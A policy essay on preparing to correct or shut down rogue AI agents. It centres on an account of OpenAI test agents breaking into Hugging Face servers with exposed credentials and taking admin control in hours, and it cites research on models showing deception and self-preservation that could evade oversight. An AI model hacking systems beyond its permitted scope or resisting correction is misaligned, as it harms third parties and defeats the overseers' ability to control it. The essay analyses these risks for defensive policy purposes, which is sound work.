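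Even so, OpenAI took until late July to find every running version of a model that only a few of its own staff used. A government looking for copies on other people's computers would have a much harder job. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

Identifying the attacker took some luck. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the same agents had run on anonymously rented machines, investigators might not have been able to connect those clues to a company.

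A government would need to know who was responsible for an attack before it could choose a response. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior national security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. A response that makes sense against a foreign government could be useless or dangerous if the attacker is a faulty agent from a domestic company.

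#### Speed

The agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Most of their activity ended before anyone at OpenAI understood it. Message traffic peaked on 11 July and had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause. A legal duty to report within 24 hours would therefore not have stopped them.

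The slow response was avoidable, however, because OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning. A rule that paused any test after an alert like the one on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in, though it would also have delayed some test results. Human institutions may still be too slow once an attack is under way.

Future incidents may give less warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale of warning levels that rises from isolated incidents to a complete failure of control. Such a scale is useful only if trouble builds up gradually. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. That forecast may be wrong, but a policy that depends on always getting six weeks' notice would be reckless.

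The evidence is limited because METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, some messages were missing, and they had to use often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records. The tests also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but METR did not set out to check this. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such agents can do than of how often a deployed agent would do it.

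### Reaching copies that have spread

At Hugging Face, the agents depended on models running at OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse case, in which a hostile AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He examined three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice:

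- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would have a strong effect over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings might shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.
- Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread. But the internet has no central switch, a capable AI might find other routes, and emergency services and payments would suffer badly.
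- Purpose-built programs could hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the programs might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan ahead and concentrate on preventing such a situation. His paper doesn't show that smaller measures would fail, because he deliberately left them out. He thinks cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if officials know which computers to target. His scenario also assumes an AI that can keep going without human maintenance, which is far beyond anything the Hugging Face agents did.

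A milder version of the problem already exists, since nobody can recall a downloaded model and many people who run one never install fixes. The danger is limited because downloadable models are less capable than the best hosted ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. If they are right, within a year copies that no developer controls will be able to do much of what only hosted agents can do today.

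### Resistance to correction and dependence

Researchers have found warning signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models, and these behaviors could help more capable models evade human oversight, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

An agent could also go uncorrected because people can't bring themselves to switch it off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats this as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it or can't agree to stop using it.

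So far, people have managed to remove models when they wanted to. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within hours, and OpenAI stopped its research model and delayed its next release after the break-in. But these cases were easy because users of GPT-4o and Fable 5 had other models, and the research model had no customers. Nobody has tried to remove an agent that a whole industry had relied on for years, so the evidence neither confirms nor refutes this premise.

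### The case for gradual correction

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the argument for controlling AI before release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can manage AI much as they have managed other powerful technologies, by finding faults and strengthening defences as it spreads.

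One argument is based on how organisations adopt technology. A sensible company would soon stop using a robot that ignored traffic laws or stole because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and wouldn't put it in charge of anything more important. On this view, an agent has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so dangerous misunderstandings should show up while they are still easy to fix.

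They also think the best defences lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. This is a strong answer to the premises about hidden and unreachable agents, because a bank that checks every new account doesn't need to find the agent behind a forged invoice.

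Narayanan and Kapoor treat an AI that deliberately hides its aims as an engineering problem, and say developers can make progress on it by examining the model's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact.

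History gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the same programs to make those systems safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, and that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time.

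Two parts of this case look weaker after 2026. The break-in happened during testing, when developers are supposed to discover that an agent is dangerous. Many organisations also don't introduce agents step by step, since most of the security professionals in the survey cited earlier had found agents at work that they hadn't known about. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to step in, but in 2025 they had seen no sign of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

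#### Data centres and physical limits

Another reason for optimism is that the most capable models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI outside human control would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People could contain it by cutting off any of these, although it might survive locally with fewer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that governments develop the technical means for a coordinated halt before they need one.

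However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't break the laws of physics or mathematics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that people may be able to build dependable safeguards on these limits. For example, a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible 128-bit encryption key.

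However, the agents in July didn't have to guess any keys, because they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. A mathematical safeguard protects a system only if people keep the keys secure. Data centres are a point of control only for models that need them, and many smaller downloadable models don't.

#### AI that helps defenders

Defenders can use AI too, which could reduce a fast agent's advantage. The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. But the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, because examining an attack can look like preparing one.

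Developers could approve security teams for less restricted models in advance, so that a team doesn't have to argue with a supplier during an attack or turn to a downloaded model without the supplier's filters. Defenders still need to check the models' results, as METR's difficulties with its own AI analysts show.

### Capability and reach

Discussions of dangerous agents often combine how capable an agent is with how easily someone can reach it. Two thought experiments separate them. In both, total harm is roughly:

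H = r × t + s × r × L

Here r is the harm per day, t is the number of days until a correction takes effect, s is the share of copies the correction never reaches, and L is the number of days those copies stay in use.

In the first hypothetical case, a highly capable agent runs only on its developer's machines and always accepts shutdown. A fault causes it to do $10 million of harm a day, and the developer stops it after nine days. No copies remain, so the total harm is $90 million.

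An agent with modest capabilities that people have copied onto 10,000 computers might do $10 of harm a day on each, or $100,000 in all. If two-thirds of its users install a fix after 30 days and the rest keep running the old version for another ten years, the agent would do $3 million of harm before the fix and about $122 million afterwards.

The modest copied agent therefore does more total harm than the hosted one, though it does a hundredth as much per day. The two also need different remedies. Correcting the hosted agent twice as fast would save $45 million, but doing the same for the copied agent would save only $1.5 million, because nearly all its harm comes from copies that never get the fix.

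Defences outside the agent help in both cases, which is the strongest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. If banks blocked half of the harmful payments, for example, they would halve r and therefore both totals.

The worst case combines the two. An agent that did $10 million of harm a day and spread as widely as the modest one would do about $12.5 billion over ten years. If downloadable models do catch up with hosted ones within months, a fault that is manageable today could become this kind of problem even if no agent escapes.

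The hosted example also depends heavily on the agent accepting shutdown. If it didn't, its developer could still cut the power, but only while the agent remained on machines the developer controlled.

### What has to exist before correction is needed

Several preparations would make later correction much easier. Most are ordinary security measures, and the events of July show what happens without them.

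An organisation's register of agents, which gives each agent an identity, should also list every model version the organisation runs. This would have helped OpenAI find the last version of its research model sooner.

Each agent also needs its own short-lived credentials. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login for the internal software server, and revoking a shared login cuts off the harmless agents as well. OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new research work after the July outage.

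Some decisions to stop an agent have to be automatic. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. Engineers install them in advance. They act without waiting for a meeting and are easy to reset. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for treating a loss of control as an emergency. On 27 June, OpenAI left the decision to the staff on call.

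An automatic stop needs a fairly accurate trigger. Suppose a short pause of the invoice agent costs its 10,000 users $100,000 in total, while a pause during a real attack saves $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in a hundred is real. About nine in every 1,009 alarms from the monitor described earlier are real, which is just below that threshold. A company could set a much more sensitive trigger for its internal tests, where a pause costs little.

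Deployers also need a tested fallback, which makes switching the agent off easier to justify under the withdrawal rule. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about governments, which are more likely to approve an emergency shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power will remain available. He also warns that lifting emergency measures before dealing with the AI itself would bring the danger back.

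Independent investigators need agreed access to records and staff. After the break-in, METR called for investigations into why an agent misbehaved and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. An inquiry would therefore be too slow to stop an attack, but it could show whether the agent is safe to restart.

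A company can add most of these measures to a hosted agent after launch, as long as it does so before people depend on the agent too heavily. Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, it can no longer control the model itself, though banks and other services can still refuse requests from unidentified agents.

### Objections about cost and power

If each of the 10,000 firms spent €2,000 a year maintaining a manual procedure, together they would spend €20 million a year on something most of them might never use. Large developers can afford security teams and automatic shutdown systems more easily than small ones, so strict requirements could also reduce competition.

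A preparation is easier to justify when it also helps with other problems. A manual procedure is also useful when the internet connection fails, and separate logins also protect against dishonest employees. RAND suggests that if AI incidents become more common, managing these risks well could become a strategic advantage for a company or a country. That seems likely for a bank whose customers value reliability, but less likely for a start-up trying to launch before its money runs out.

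The objection about power is harder to answer. Whoever issues identities to agents can refuse them to a competitor or a political opponent, and a government that can halt dangerous models could also use that power against models it finds inconvenient. Kapoor and Narayanan are especially wary of restrictions that take effect before any harm has occurred, burden people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking.

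They also argue that preventing the spread of dangerous models relies on a single point of control, which could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train them. They would rather spread defences across society. But this too requires work in advance, and they admit the US government has done little of it. The two sides therefore disagree more about restricting the release of models than about preparing for failures.

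Dividing control among several parties reduces the risk of abuse. A developer could suspend its own agent, a bank could refuse its payments, and a court could review any longer ban, but none of them could shut down every agent. The drawback is a slower response. In July, one company took nine days to connect events on its own computers with a break-in elsewhere. As a compromise, each party could impose a short pause by itself but need outside approval to extend it. Such a pause is essential against an agent that needs only 13 hours to take over another company's servers, and keeping it short limits the risk of abuse.
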